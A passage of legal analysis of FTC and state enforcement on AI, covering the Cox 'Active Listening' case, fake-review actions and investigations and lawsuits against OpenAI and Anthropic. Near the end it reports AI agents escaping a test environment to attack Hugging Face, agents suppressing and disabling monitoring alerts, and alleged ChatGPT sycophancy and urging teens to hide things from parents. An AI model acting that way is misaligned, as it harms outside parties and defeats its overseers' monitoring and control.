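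The storefront and business-opportunity cases involve large sums, but they are weak evidence of how the FTC will treat AI. Sellers made much the same promises about vending machines long before they made them about AI, and almost every commissioner of either party would have voted to sue. The Workado case is better evidence because the company's product was a real AI model and the dispute was about how well it worked.

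### Cox Media Group and "Active Listening"

Cox Media Group, which owns radio and television stations, offered small businesses an advertising service called Active Listening. In 2023 it told potential advertisers that it used AI to "identify buyers based on casual conversations in real time", according to Godoy (2026). Phones and other smart devices were meant to overhear someone talking about a leaking roof, for example, so that a local roofer could send that person an advertisement. Cox acknowledged on its website that the service was creepy but said it was definitely great for marketing.

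The FTC alleged in May 2026 that none of this was true. It said the service did not use voice data or reliably place advertisements in the areas customers wanted, and that Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The firms also told customers that people had opted in to being overheard. They based this claim on people's acceptance of the terms of service required to use an app, which the FTC said was not consent to anything so invasive.

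Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each, a total of $930,000 for refunds to Cox's customers. The orders bar all three from misrepresenting their advertising services, their use of voice data or people's consent to it. Ferguson and Meador voted 2–0 to accept the settlements, and the FTC (2026) announced the final orders on 27 August.

The FTC accused MindSift and 1010 Digital Works both of deceiving customers themselves and of giving Cox the means to do so. They had supplied marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions that misled small businesses about what Active Listening could do. The charge about Cox relied on the doctrine of means and instrumentalities, which was also the basis for Count I of the Rytr complaint. The same two commissioners who cancelled the Rytr order used the doctrine here five months later.

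The Active Listening case is consistent with the Rytr reversal. The order setting aside the Rytr consent order preserved supplying deceptive marketing material as one of the grounds for liability, and Ferguson had accepted that ground in 2024. MindSift's and 1010's statements about Active Listening were false regardless of who repeated them, whereas a Rytr draft might have been true, edited or never used. The case shows that Ferguson and Meador narrowed the doctrine without abandoning it, and that a supplier to an AI business can still be liable for what the business tells its customers.

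The FTC also wrote that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting people's voices without adequate consent would itself have violated Section 5. It did not charge this, because the collection never happened. But the remark is hard to reconcile with DiResta's description of the FTC as having curtailed enforcement over "the actual capabilities of AI products" and concentrating on false statements about them. By the FTC's reasoning, collecting the voices without adequate consent would have been unlawful even if Cox had described the product honestly to advertisers.

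### Fake reviews after Rytr

On 22 December 2025, the FTC announced both the cancellation of the Rytr order and warning letters to ten companies about fake or improper reviews. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) presents the cancellation and the letters as parts of the same policy on reviews. Fox Rothschild describes the FTC as shifting its focus from the technology that can produce fake reviews to the people who publish them.

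The letters warned of possible violations of the Consumer Review Rule, which had been in force for fourteen months. They were the first public enforcement action under the rule, according to Inside Privacy. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC told each company it had "reason to believe" the company was violating or had violated the rule, but said this was not a formal determination. The FTC's published examples included paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, and collecting reviews from people with no real experience of the product.

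The FTC redacted the companies' names and the conduct that prompted each letter, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the ten used AI to write reviews or had been a Rytr customer. Rytr's usage records would have been an obvious place to look for suspects.

Two cases followed in spring 2026. In April the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly helped children and teenagers grow taller. Most of the complaint concerned the lack of evidence that the product worked, but the FTC also alleged that the company offered customers incentives for five-star reviews, had employees post fake reviews, and created fake social media profiles to praise itself (Dudukovich, 2026, *Seeing Stars*).

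On 11 May the Justice Department, acting on a notification from the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service. The complaint alleges that Premium posed as a local repair business in many places but employed no technicians. Its staff and their close relatives allegedly wrote five-star reviews for the fictitious businesses, which it illustrated with photographs of real people, and it bought more fake reviews. When customers called, overseas staff pretended to be nearby, charged a fee, and often failed to find anyone qualified to do the work, according to Inside Privacy. The government is seeking civil penalties.

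Premium's alleged scheme recalls the Rytr subscriber who drafted reviews for garage door repair companies in many cities. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but it shows how a case against the publisher of the reviews avoids the gaps in the Rytr complaint. Premium allegedly posted the reviews online about its own business, and customers paid for repairs that never came, so no one has to argue about whether a draft might have had an honest use.

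The approach is also slow. The FTC brought only two cases in the rule's first nineteen months, while one company's records showed hundreds of heavy users. Both defendants had allegedly done much worse than post fake reviews, and Dudukovich remarks that no legitimate business would knowingly behave as they did. The FTC has not yet shown that it will pursue an otherwise respectable restaurant that fills its page with AI-written reviews from invented diners. Premium had also bought reviews, and the published accounts of the complaint do not mention any action against the seller.

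Congress has given the FTC a more direct way to reach intermediaries for one kind of AI abuse. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires online platforms to remove certain sexual images posted without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request. The FTC has had the power to enforce this duty since 19 May 2026, and it told senators in *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that it was preparing a website for complaints against platforms. In Rytr, the FTC left open how much a company must know before it has to act. The Act settles this for the images it covers, because a platform does not have to search for them but must act once a victim requests removal.

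### Inquiries into AI developers

The FTC has also begun to question the companies that build the most capable AI models. Its two main inquiries have not led to any complaints and are not findings that anyone broke the law.

The FTC's 2025 study of companion chatbots covers Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked the companies about effects on children, how they enforce age limits and how they make money from users' engagement. A developer that tells the FTC in writing that it has measured a harm would find it hard to argue later that it had no reason to expect that harm.

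The more serious inquiry followed several incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks, according to Walker (2026) in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. The probe had begun that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

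On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a source quoted in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

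This is hard to reconcile with the view that the FTC has retreated from AI. Ferguson has accused AI companies of frightening the public so that policymakers will build a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, but he has also said that AI systems should not be released if they are unsafe. These positions are compatible if he thinks existing law is enough to punish unsafe companies and new rules would mostly protect the large ones.

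The AI Action Plan does not clearly prevent Ferguson from pursuing the investigation, because the plan's review covers investigations begun under the previous administration, and this one began under him. The investigation could still be a considerable burden. On the day the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, the company told prospective investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. In Rytr, though, the FTC faulted its predecessors for having no evidence about what Rytr knew or how people used its tool. Demanding documents would let the FTC get that kind of evidence about Anthropic.

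### What the states can do

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws, many of which resemble Section 5, and the FTC's decisions about Rytr do not bind them. Any state could have sued the company, though none appears to have done so. A state can join the federal government in a suit, as Illinois did against Premium Home Service, or file its own, as Minnesota did against the same company on the same day.

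States have moved faster than the FTC against OpenAI. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and in September its attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction over allegedly inadequate safety measures. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in October. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). California sued in November over a different kind of conduct.

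| | The eight states | California |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 14 October 2026, in each state's own courts | 16 November 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court |
| Main subject | What ChatGPT tells its users, especially teenagers | How OpenAI develops and tests its models |
| Legal basis | State consumer protection laws | The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |
| Penalty sought | $10,000 per violation in Arkansas | $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants |
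| Other demands | In Arkansas, a pause on advanced model testing | Changes to OpenAI's practices, restitution and surrender of profits |

The eight states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to seem agreeable so that users would trust it, and exposed them to harm. Iowa alleges that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have shared with it, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Arkansas accuses OpenAI of hiding ChatGPT's risks, according to Stan (2026) in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. OpenAI says it has built protections for younger users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks.

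California's case centres on Hugging Face. The state alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. OpenAI answered that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the suit appears to single it out.

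None of these allegations has gone to trial. The states have reason to think such suits can work, because in August 2026 Meta settled nearly every state's claims by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. But 42 attorneys general had joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, far more than have sued OpenAI. Like Rytr's settlement, a settlement here would also mean that the courts don't decide how far consumer protection law extends to an AI developer.

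### Applying the Rytr reasoning to AI developers

Holding a developer to its own safety claims is consistent with the Rytr decision. If a company tells customers that its AI agents cannot reach the internet during tests, but knows that they have done so repeatedly, the company itself has made a false statement, and the FTC would not need to blame it for anyone else's fraud. Omissions can also be deceptive, so the alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27 would matter if OpenAI had implied that its public list was complete.

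Proving that the statement mattered to consumers would be harder. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may not care how its maker tests unreleased models, but a hospital that gives AI agents access to its computers would. Vague assurances are also a poor basis for a case, because a court may treat "we take safety seriously" as advertising puffery. The FTC needs a specific promise, an audience that relied on it, and evidence that it was false, which is probably why it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for their marketing materials as well as their incident records.

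Under a policy based only on deception, the developer that promises least is the safest from liability. Such a policy may also punish companies for candour. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint used OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company's lawyers might conclude that it should publish less. An unfairness claim avoids this problem because it does not depend on what a company has said.

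Ferguson had users' crimes in mind in 2024. If a scammer uses ChatGPT to write convincing emails, OpenAI is in much the same position as the maker of a word processor, and the FTC would have to show that OpenAI knew or had reason to know what the scammer was doing. The FTC would face the same difficulty with an allegation that ChatGPT helped someone plan an attack on other people, because the harm would again come through a user's actions.

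That defence does not work when the chatbot harms the user directly. If a teenager asks ChatGPT about medication and gets a dangerous answer, no third party has misused the product, and the teenager was using it for its intended purpose. The eight states' suits include both kinds of allegation, and Rytr would give OpenAI a much better argument against those involving third-party misuse than against those involving direct harm. OpenAI may well make that argument, because some state courts look to the FTC's interpretation of Section 5 when they apply their own laws.

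An attack by AI agents during a developer's own test is even less like Rytr. The Hugging Face attack involved no dishonest customer. OpenAI chose the models, gave them the task and built the environment that failed to contain them. The FTC could define the unfair practice as running a dangerous test without adequate isolation, much as the court in Qchex blamed the company for sending out cheques without verifying them. The agency would then not have to decide whether a company is responsible for a model's choices as it would be for an employee's.

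The FTC would still have to satisfy the unfairness test that it accused its predecessors of ignoring. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Those customers could not have protected themselves, but the FTC would need to show that their injury was substantial or that a much worse one was likely. It would also have to weigh the benefits of the hacking tests, since a developer that never runs them will release its models without knowing whether they can hack.

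The strongest case would therefore rest on a cheap precaution that OpenAI skipped and that would have left the test just as useful. OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. This suggests better precautions were available, although courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier fault.
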